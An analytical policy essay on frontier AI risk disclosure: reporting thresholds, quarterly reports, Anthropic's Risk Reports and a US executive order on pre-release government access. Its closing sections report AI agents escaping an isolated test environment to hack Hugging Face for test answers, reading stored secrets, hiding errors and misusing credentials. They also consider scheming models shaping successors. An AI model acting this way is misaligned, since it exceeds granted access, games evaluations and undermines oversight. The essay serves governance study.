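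A quick agreement between companies looks more realistic, though they have reasons to resist it. According to Mengesha, firms like to keep their triggers vague because precise ones limit their freedom when competition is fierce. Experts also haven't settled where the red lines should be. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a meeting at which 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from frontier developers and government institutes, were still trying to identify which risks were unacceptable. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda, proposes combining the thresholds companies have already published into a minimum they all support. That would be a sensible place to start, since it would be close to the companies' existing policies.

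### Has anyone adopted it?

No developer or institute appears to have adopted the zoning scheme. Pistillo and Stix wanted a reporting system in place by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Four days before the summit, Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) reported that UK AISI had selected the paper for a conference, but named no company or institute using the scheme.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes parts of the idea. It added "Tracked Capability Levels" below the company's critical ones. They cover weapons, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), but not hacking. One concerns stealth and a model's awareness of its situation, much like the middle zones of the scheming example. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.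 When a model reaches a threshold, the company assesses how close the danger is and draws up a response plan. This early warning is for the company itself, and the levels don't form a chain in which each skill depends on the last.

Chinese researchers developed a similar idea. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed "yellow lines" to signal when a model was getting close to a red line and needed stricter testing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply yellow and red lines to models that anyone can download. The framework, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI, recommends a restricted or gradual release for models in the yellow zone and no release for those in the red zone.

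These zones reflect overall risk, including who might misuse a model and how well society could cope, so they don't measure capability alone. But downloadable models strengthen the case for early notice, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw one that runs on its own computers. A warning on release day would come too late to stop a downloadable model from spreading.

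Companies still differ in what they promise to tell governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI a score of 25% for sharing information with governments and other companies, largely because its policy said only that it "may" do so. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still recommended a dedicated organisation through which the industry could share information about security threats and incidents.

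## The case for reporting on a fixed schedule

Companies can agree on a date much more easily than on a set of zones. Even if they can't settle which hacking skills depend on others, they could still agree to report four times a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for this in 2025. He had considered requiring a report soon after a model crosses a risk threshold, but he thought companies' thresholds were too coarse for that to be enough and that better ones would be hard to choose in advance.

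### Why not at release, or at first internal use?

Greenblatt objects most to the rule that a company must publish its findings before it can release a model. The rule would add to the rush before a launch, and he thinks tying the paperwork to launch may also lead people to act as though the danger starts then, even if they know that someone could steal a model while only staff are using it.

The rule also doesn't cover models that a company never releases. This gap matters most when a company's internal models are far ahead of its public ones, which could happen because of secrecy or because AI is speeding up the company's research. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A rule tied to general release would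 require no reports on new Anthropic models during the pause, even if the company's staff were using them every day. One reply to Greenblatt added that such rules could encourage secrecy by giving companies a reason not to release a model.

For now, Greenblatt opposes the obvious fix of making the report due when staff start using the model, because he thinks it would make the rush worse. The rules would also get more complicated as companies trained and used models in more complicated ways, and companies would resist publishing information about products they hadn't launched.

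He would prefer a report every quarter. If a company had used a model internally for longer than a set period, and the model was clearly more capable than anything the company had released, the next report would have to cover it. To limit the burden on companies, this requirement could apply only above a certain level of ability, and companies could have a few months' grace so that they didn't reveal an upcoming launch. His second choice is a report within about a month of each release, which would reduce the pressure at launch but still leave out unreleased models. He accepts that neither may be practical if companies can't build a reporting process outside their release routine.

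Fixed dates can also lead to rushed testing. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished some tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It said the extra days had made the tests better, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (drawing out a model's full ability). This is some evidence against quarterly reports, though a company can miss a quarterly deadline by three days without delaying a product.

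### The margin between reports

Under any schedule, a company will train and use models that its last report did not examine. Until the next report, outsiders have to treat the older models as evidence about the newer ones. Greenblatt thinks this is acceptable if progress is fairly slow and smooth and the safeguards have some margin. The safeguards should be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six.

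The margin depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year. Together, these gains have the same effect as a ninefold increase in training scale. If progress were twice as fast, a year would bring two years' worth of gains, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

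An earlier version of the policy mentioned a sixfold margin. Progress would use up that margin in 298 days at a ninefold increase per year, or in 149 days at an 81-fold increase per year.

Measuring the margin is harder. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold figure, and that it had relied on rough predictions because no technique could give confident ones. Progress isn't always smooth, either. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles. A margin based on the usual pace might not have covered that step.

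### How long a finding would wait

Suppose a company reports every P days and needs D days to prepare each report after the cutoff for new evidence. A finding made just before the cutoff is reported D days later, but one made just after it has to go in the next report, P + D days later. If findings are equally likely on any day, the average delay is P/2 + D days.

For quarterly reports with 30 days of preparation, the average delay is 91/2 + 30, or about 75 days, and the maximum is 121 days. Preparation can take longer than that. For a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished 67 days later, on 26 October, with reviews by an internal team and METR. The table shows how much longer preparation adds to the delay.

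| Schedule | Days between reports (P) | Days of preparation (D) | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 30 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Quarterly | 91 | 30 | About 75 | 121 |
| Quarterly, prepared as slowly as the pilot | 91 | 67 | About 112 | 158 |
| Every six months | 182 | 30 | 121 | 212 |

The safety margin has to last for the longest wait, because the evidence in one report has to serve until the next one appears. At the normal pace in Anthropic's example, a sixfold margin would be enough for every schedule in the table. At double that pace, it would last 149 days, which is too short for six-monthly reports and long enough for quarterly ones only if the company prepares them quickly.

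Each day of waiting matters more when progress is faster. If progress doubled in speed, 121 days would bring as much of it as 242 days do now. To allow no more progress between cutoff and next report than before, the longest wait would have to fall to about 60 days. A company that needed 30 days to prepare a report would then have to report monthly. One that needed 67 days could not meet the limit however often it reported. Greenblatt also expects that reports would have to become more frequent if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

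### Compared with reporting at release

Under a release-based rule, a company doesn't have to report a finding until it launches the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for at least 195 days before release, so even the slowest quarterly report would have come out at least 74 days before the launch. In the example of a biology threshold crossed on 1 March and a model released on 1 September, quarterly reporting would have disclosed the crossing on 15 May after an average wait, or on 30 June after the longest wait.

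A fixed schedule looks worse for the 2026 models. Mythos Preview's system card came out 42 days after staff began using the model, a month sooner than the average quarterly report. Any scheduled report on Astra would have come out after the model's release, because OpenAI released it 28 days after the finding and a report takes 30 days to prepare. If OpenAI had reported by calendar quarter, the finding of 6 August would have gone into a report with a cutoff of 30 September and come out on 30 October, 57 days after the release.

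A quarterly report would be a poor replacement for system cards when companies launch quickly. It would be more useful as an addition, with each finding due in whichever document came first. This would change very little for a model released within six weeks, but findings about a model that never came out would be published within four months instead of being delayed indefinitely.

### Reports that already follow a calendar

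California law requires quarterly summaries on internal use, but these are confidential. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, which were introduced by version 3 of its policy and are due every three to six months. That version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

Each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model publicly available on that date. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has decided that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating research. Any model Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research must be covered even without such a decision.

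This is close to Greenblatt's proposal, but it has two important limits. Anthropic judges for itself whether an internal model's risks are significantly greater, and it does not have to include an internal model that is exceptional only at biology or hacking, because neither is on the list for unreleased models. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the reports leave hacking out of their main threats. A finding like the one about Astra might therefore never have to appear in a Risk Report.

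Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that scheduled reporting can bring out information about an unreleased model. Anthropic published it on 14 August, using the full 30 days after the coverage date of 15 July. The report revealed Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the best model in the same family available to customers. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead.

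The same report disclosed that Anthropic had failed to run its bioweapon filters on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this more than three months after the gap closed. A company that reports on a schedule can disclose only the problems it has already noticed, and Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February, while the filters were still off.

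Thirty days is also a long time at the current pace. Mowshowitz remarks that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date, so readers had to look elsewhere for information about its risks. Anthropic partly fills these gaps with system cards. The Opus 4.8 card, for example, has sections on how the model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report.

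Independent checking adds more delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. METR, which had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

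OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's progress. OpenAI contains the model during research, tests and monitors it during internal use, and protects against misuse after release. The document covers incidents and their disclosure separately. Its most exact timing is for control of the model. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

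In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further by proposing that companies be required to write a structured safety document before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Companies would then do the analysis much earlier than they would for a quarterly report, but they could write the document without showing it to anyone outside the company.

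The law does require OpenAI to report periodically. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* maps its controls to the EU Code and California's act, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The Code's six-monthly updates and California's summaries go to officials, so they would do little to help a hospital or a software company.

An outside organisation can also set the dates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March. A shared window makes the companies easier to compare and prevents any of them from waiting for a flattering moment to report. Anthropic's range of three to six months leaves it more room to wait.

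### Findings that can't wait

The main objection to a schedule is that a dangerous finding could sit in a draft for months. Four months is too long if a model can already break into hospital computer systems, and shortening the cycle helps only up to a point because each report takes time to write. The usual answer is to add a separate trigger that requires developers to report urgent findings before the next scheduled report.

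Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. That is a quarter of the longest wait under a quarterly schedule, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that decision, and the requirement covers the same two kinds of risk that the Risk Reports cover for internal models. OpenAI's overnight notice about Astra was much faster.

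Both companies also started publishing more about incidents in 2026. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six cases and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The cases involved unreleased models, which had done things like hide errors and misuse credentials (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the company's effort to publish more reports between its scheduled ones. Some of its cases involved government websites, and Anthropic had already briefed the White House and told the agencies concerned. These reports covered what models had done rather than what tests showed they could do, but a company could handle an alarming test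 result the same way.

Adding a trigger for urgent reports brings back the problem of choosing thresholds, which Greenblatt wanted to avoid. The problem is smaller when companies also report regularly, because the thresholds no longer have to catch everything important. A company can limit urgent reports to the few severe levels already in its safety framework and keep the first notice to a paragraph.

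The company would still decide whether a finding was urgent, and it could be tempted to save an awkward one for the next report. Requiring the company to date every finding would help, because readers could then see how long it had waited to report each one.

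## The case for confidential government access shortly before release

A developer may have good reason not to immediately publish an urgent finding, such as a way to break into software that hospitals use. Supporters of confidential access want the developer to give its government both the finding and the model a few weeks before release. Officials could then warn the hospitals privately, and the public would get its report at launch.

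### Why officials want the model itself

An agency such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) already handles classified material, and its staff can go to prison for leaking it. It also knows about threats that developers don't. Suppose it has learned how a foreign state plans to shut down part of the power grid. It can't show the plan to the developer's staff, most of whom lack security clearance. The developer therefore can't test whether a new model would make the plan easier to carry out, or report the result, so the agency has to run the test itself.

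Access also lets officials check a developer's claims. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a fully protected model's refusal is weak evidence that it can't do the task, and a thief who stole the model might be able to remove the protections.

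Officials with access would still need the developer's own results, as Mulani and Whittlestone argued. For example, an agency with only a few weeks would struggle to repeat a long trial with human participants.

### How the practice grew

The first formal arrangements date from 2024. That April, the US and British governments agreed to work together on testing advanced models. In August, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

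CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities and completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST announced no minimum period of access, so a developer could perhaps comply with its agreement by sending a model a week before launch.

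The White House became involved after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, the model's skill at finding software flaws alarmed intelligence agencies and the cybersecurity industry, and the administration changed its tone on AI safety within weeks. The change was considerable, since the president had revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.

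Trump also hesitated before signing. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he was due to sign a new order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* that the president feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June.

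### What the June order provides

The text of Executive Order 14409, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process. It works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's hacking abilities. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
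2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

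Because the benchmark is secret, attackers can't study it and developers can't train their models to score well or badly on it. But outsiders also can't judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so even a company that takes part might not learn exactly why its model qualified.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public can use the model. For example, Mythos Preview went only to selected partners on 7 April. If the order had been in force, government access could have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model and about three months before the public could use a model of the same class.

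Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. The order covers access to the model but has no clause on sharing the developer's own test results. It also rules out using the process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If officials find something alarming, they can warn the company and prepare defenders, but the order gives them no power to stop the launch.

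To help those defenders, the order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators within 30 days. The clearinghouse finds software flaws, checks that they are real and decides which to fix first. If a new model found a flaw in the software that runs water pumps, the clearinghouse could confirm it and get a patch to the water companies before criminals learned of the flaw. The order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

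This is the most persuasive part of the case for confidential access, because it couldn't be done safely through a public notice or a quarterly report. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it. Putting two other agencies in the clearinghouse reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

The division of labour is also a little odd. CAISI had the most relevant experience, and NIST describes it as the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. Yet the order gives the leading roles to the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, and only a consultative role to CAISI's parent department. CAISI had announced its agreements four weeks earlier, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooks in calling the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before release.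 But the order did involve the intelligence agencies and the White House far more closely than those agreements had.

### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

The draft that Trump rejected in May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the retreat to complaints of overregulation.

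Little else changed. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a "minor win" for the technology industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war", because the president had signed practically the same document. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) likewise describes the text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May.

The number of days matters a good deal, however. In the invented hacking example from the case for reporting at discovery, a model could break into well-defended systems by 12 April, and the company released it on 1 July. The table shows when access could begin if the company released the model to everyone on 1 July, and when it could begin if trusted partners got the model a month earlier.

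| Maximum access | Start, with no partner stage | Compared with 12 April | Start, if partners get the model on 1 June | Compared with 12 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 17 June | 66 days after | 18 May | 36 days after |
| 30 days | 1 June | 50 days after | 2 May | 20 days after |
| 90 days | 2 April | 10 days before | 3 March | 40 days before |

With a 90-day window, officials could have had access to the model before it became so dangerous, provided that the NSA's threshold was low enough to cover it by then. A 30-day window would give them access only afterwards. Adding a partner stage gains as much time as lengthening the window by a month, so a careful staged release could make up for some of what the government lost in the negotiations.

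Industry's objection is easier to understand when a release is fast. OpenAI released Astra 28 days after it found that it could not rule out the Critical level. If it had offered the government a full 90 days of access from the date of that finding, the release would have slipped from 3 September to 4 November. Two months is a serious delay for a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks. A full 30 days would have delayed the release by only two days, and 14 days would have fitted within the existing schedule.

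A very short window can also leave testing unfinished, as happened with the UK institute's tests of Astra. Thirty days looks like a reasonable compromise for a model that moves quickly from discovery to launch. A 30-day window would have helped much less with GPT-4, because OpenAI would have had the trained model for at least 165 days before the government's access began.

### From a voluntary process to White House requests

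The government tried to influence a launch before the new process was in place. In June it reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June, 24 days after Trump signed the order and more than a month before the framework was due. By July, the White House was reportedly also influencing who got access to new models.

This was consistent with the order's plan for choosing partners together, but the rules for doing so did not yet exist. Lawfare had published an analysis of the order and its background titled "AI Governance by Phone Call", a phrase that suits the GPT-5.6 request well. Such a request can be quick and flexible, but other companies cannot tell whether they will get the same treatment, and customers have no way to challenge a decision to leave them out.

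The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, roughly on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents, which the official planned to discuss with companies the next day. Classifying a hacking test makes sense, but it is harder to see why ordinary terms, such as how long access lasts and what happens when the government and a developer disagree, would need the same secrecy.

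On 29 September, Trump signed another executive order, and he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia released an accord on safety. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. A definition could affect which models future rules cover, but it doesn't require anyone to share findings.

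The accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has more substance. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

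None of these reported terms requires a company to tell the government anything, so a dangerous finding would go to the auditor and the board committee but might go no further. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and acknowledged that turning the commitments into law over time might make sense.

Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). If that committee receives companies' findings, it could become a new route for them to reach the government. As reported, though, the accord was mostly about companies checking themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its message as "Press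 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some of the accord's measures were already in place or promised.

### When one government limits another's access

The British institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and complaints about its access began soon after it was founded. Companies promised at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their upcoming models. Access later improved greatly, but unevenly.

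In those cases the companies decided how much the institute saw. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the institute. This probably explains why Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month without a British test. To outsiders, the lack of a test had looked like the company's own decision. In October, the White House reportedly reversed its position.

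A government has some reason to restrict a secret it has just learned, because every extra recipient could leak it and early knowledge of a powerful hacking tool is useful to spies. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so the risk of a leak is a weaker argument for excluding its institute than for excluding almost any other country's. The US also loses by excluding it, because British testers may catch problems that American testers miss.

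The companies had no legal duty to show Britain their models, and they depend on the US government for contracts and goodwill. Few would refuse such a request just to protect a voluntary arrangement with another country. The episode therefore exposes a weakness in relying on the developer's home government to pass on warnings. Pistillo and Stix expected institutes to alert their counterparts abroad, but here the home government reportedly tried to stop a foreign institute from finding out for itself.

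Countries without a well-established institute are worse off, as Germany's limited contact with Anthropic over Mythos Preview showed. German hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so an attacker with the model could exploit the same flaws in both. A patch would help everyone who installed it, but a private warning to American hospitals would not reach German ones unless somebody passed it on.

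Other governments have said that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone, in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November. Trump has been less enthusiastic about cooperation, at least with China. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but that Trump stressed he had not wanted to do much because the US was ahead.

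### How voluntary should it be?

The administration's main argument for a voluntary scheme is that burdensome rules would slow American companies and help their competitors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". In September, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and that there was no second place in the race with China.

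There is also a practical argument for leaving access voluntary. A company that trusts an agency may show it more than a law would require, as developers did when they gave CAISI unreleased models without safeguards. If the agency could block a launch, the company's lawyers would probably want to control every contact.

Some people in industry fear that the voluntary system will become mandatory, and companies may already be under some pressure to join. Levi and colleagues, at the law firm Skadden, note that the order has no penalties for staying out, but warn that companies that do could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, federal cybersecurity help or early access to other companies' models as trusted partners.

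These incentives are strongest for large American companies that want to sell to the government, and most of those already cooperate with CAISI. They are much weaker for a startup with no federal business, and weaker still for a Chinese developer, which has strong reasons to keep an unreleased model away from the NSA. The scheme therefore covers the companies whose models are most capable today, but it would miss a dangerous model from almost any other developer.

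Critics who want stronger rules worry more about the companies that do take part. Senator Josh Hawley supported the June order but told Roll Call (2026) that he "would go farther". His bill with Senator Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced systems. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, said in the same article that voluntary reviews were not enough for models such as Mythos, and wanted Congress to act.

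The September accord drew similar complaints. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. But Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

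The critics are right that a voluntary scheme is least reliable when it matters most, because a company that expects officials to ask for a long delay has a reason to offer them only two days of access, or none. But a mandatory scheme would also need an agency that can test models quickly, so the work CAISI and the NSA are doing now would be useful under either scheme.

### Mostly about hacking, and mostly at the end

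The June order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The model in the earlier example could help a novice make a biological weapon, but that ability alone would not make it a covered frontier model. The government's 30 days would begin only if the model was also good enough at hacking.

CAISI's agreements can fill part of this gap because they cover capabilities relevant to national security more broadly. The September accord lists biological and chemical threats too, but its reported terms give the government no role in checking them. A developer with an alarming biology result can therefore take it to CAISI, but has no stated deadline for doing so.

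Another problem with tying access to a planned release is that the 30-day period never begins if a company keeps a model for its own staff. The order lets developers consult the government at any time about a model under development, and CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased. Officials may therefore learn of some in-house models anyway, but the company decides when to tell them.

A notice at discovery would make the access period more useful. If officials had known on 12 April that the model in the hacking example had crossed the red line, they could have prepared tests and alerted the clearinghouse before they received their copy on 1 June. Without the notice, they might spend the first days of access finding out what the developer had known for seven weeks.

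Patches and better safeguards would protect the public, but the public would learn little. Ball and Kokotajlo's democratic objection to secrecy therefore applies until launch, and perhaps longer. The order subjects government access to nondisclosure requirements, so if officials advised against a release and the company went ahead, customers might never find out.

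## Whether serious harm can occur before release

Government access in the last weeks before launch and a system card on release day are enough if little can go wrong earlier, but both may come too late if a model can do serious damage while only its developer has it. Greenblatt objects to tying reports to launches because people start acting as though the danger begins at launch. The strength of that objection also depends on how much can happen beforehand. Events in 2026 showed that an unreleased model can harm an outside company, though the damage documented so far is modest.

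Companies often keep a model long enough before release for serious harm to occur. Stix and colleagues collected the little information that was public by early 2025 on how long companies wait. Besides GPT-4, which OpenAI held for about six months, they cite Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and did not open to outsiders until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out six months later. A long wait can be a sign of caution, and the researchers praise OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine. But during that time someone could steal the model, it could do damage while staff were testing or using it, or the company could use it to build a more dangerous successor.

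### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model where its developer can't switch it off. Stix and colleagues name foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Toner leads, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models and quickly adapt them. CSET thinks it could take years to develop defences that protect even some models from state attackers.

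Part of CSET's reasoning suggests that theft is a bigger problem after release, because a model is harder to protect when many untrusted people are using it. A company could keep an unreleased model on a few isolated machines, although its staff would then get much less use out of it.

OpenAI's systems were not very secure in July 2026. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's own AI agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. The agents started inside the network, so an outside thief would have had a harder job, but the breach suggests those systems would hold up poorly against a skilled intruder who had already got in.

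There seems to be no public record of anyone stealing an unreleased frontier model and doing harm with it. To prepare for a theft, a government would need to know that the model exists, what it can do with its safeguards removed, and how well the company guards it. It would need this information as soon as a dangerous checkpoint exists, since a thief can take an unfinished model. After a theft, it would need to hear about it within hours or days. The public could do much less with the information, and publishing security details could help the next thief.

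### Misuse and mistakes inside the company

Stix and colleagues expect internal models to have weaker safeguards than public ones. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards can make a model less capable, so a company may be tempted to relax them for its own staff. It also has less commercial reason to perfect safeguards that no customer will see.

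An internal model may also have much more access, including the ability to read the company's private code, use its computing clusters and change its software. Without firm limits, it could have permission to alter its own training or the systems that monitor it. Usually an engineer must approve code that a model has written, but models may come to write code faster than people can review it.

A dishonest employee could use an unreleased model to attack someone, or tamper with the training of the next model so that it and its successors stayed loyal to that employee. An honest employee could cause harm just by testing a model in a badly isolated environment. The researchers acknowledged in 2025 that their account was speculative because outsiders could see little, but the Hugging Face breach has since provided an example.

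To judge this risk, an outsider would need to know what the model can do, which systems it can reach, which safeguards are off and who is watching it. They would need this information before the test or internal use begins, because damage can follow within days. They would also need updates, since Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the worst behaviour. A developer that notices its model has entered someone else's systems needs to tell the owner immediately.

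### Building a successor

The third route is slower. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions by having its models do AI research. If one of those models were scheming, it could gather resources and influence its successors while writing their code and running experiments on them. Even if the models behaved well, the company could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

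No one has documented a model causing serious harm before its release, and the evidence on whether such harm is close is mixed. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview was fairly reassuring, but the company's unreleased Model 2 later came closer to substituting for its researchers.

When OpenAI went back over its records after the Hugging Face breach, it found a small warning sign of flawed training. According to Sabin, agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. If models were running most of the training themselves, fewer people would be able to notice such problems.

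An outsider would need to know how much of the research the models are doing, whether progress is speeding up, and how much of the work people still check. Regular reports over many months, ideally starting before the work speeds up, would be more useful for this than a single test score, which would show little of it. A report at release could miss the problem entirely, because the developer might never release the model doing the research.

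### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Sabin reported that an internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI (2026) described it only as a "pre-release model" in its first account of the breach, on 21 July, and added a week later that it had never meant to release the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, had been in limited preview since 26 June, so the breach did not involve only unreleased models.

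OpenAI had several warnings. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, and an internal team noticed such access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed some problems and resumed testing. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' actions had been.

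Fortune (2026) reported that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it had also told law enforcement. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it announced that its models were responsible. The announcement came 10 days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 56 days after they first reached the internet.

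It is less clear when OpenAI told the government. Reuters reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) that President Trump's technology adviser had been briefed on the disclosure by 23 July, and that Senator Mark Warner spoke to OpenAI employees after the announcement. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). OpenAI later promised to give its technical report to state attorneys general and "other relevant government authorities" once its review was complete, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

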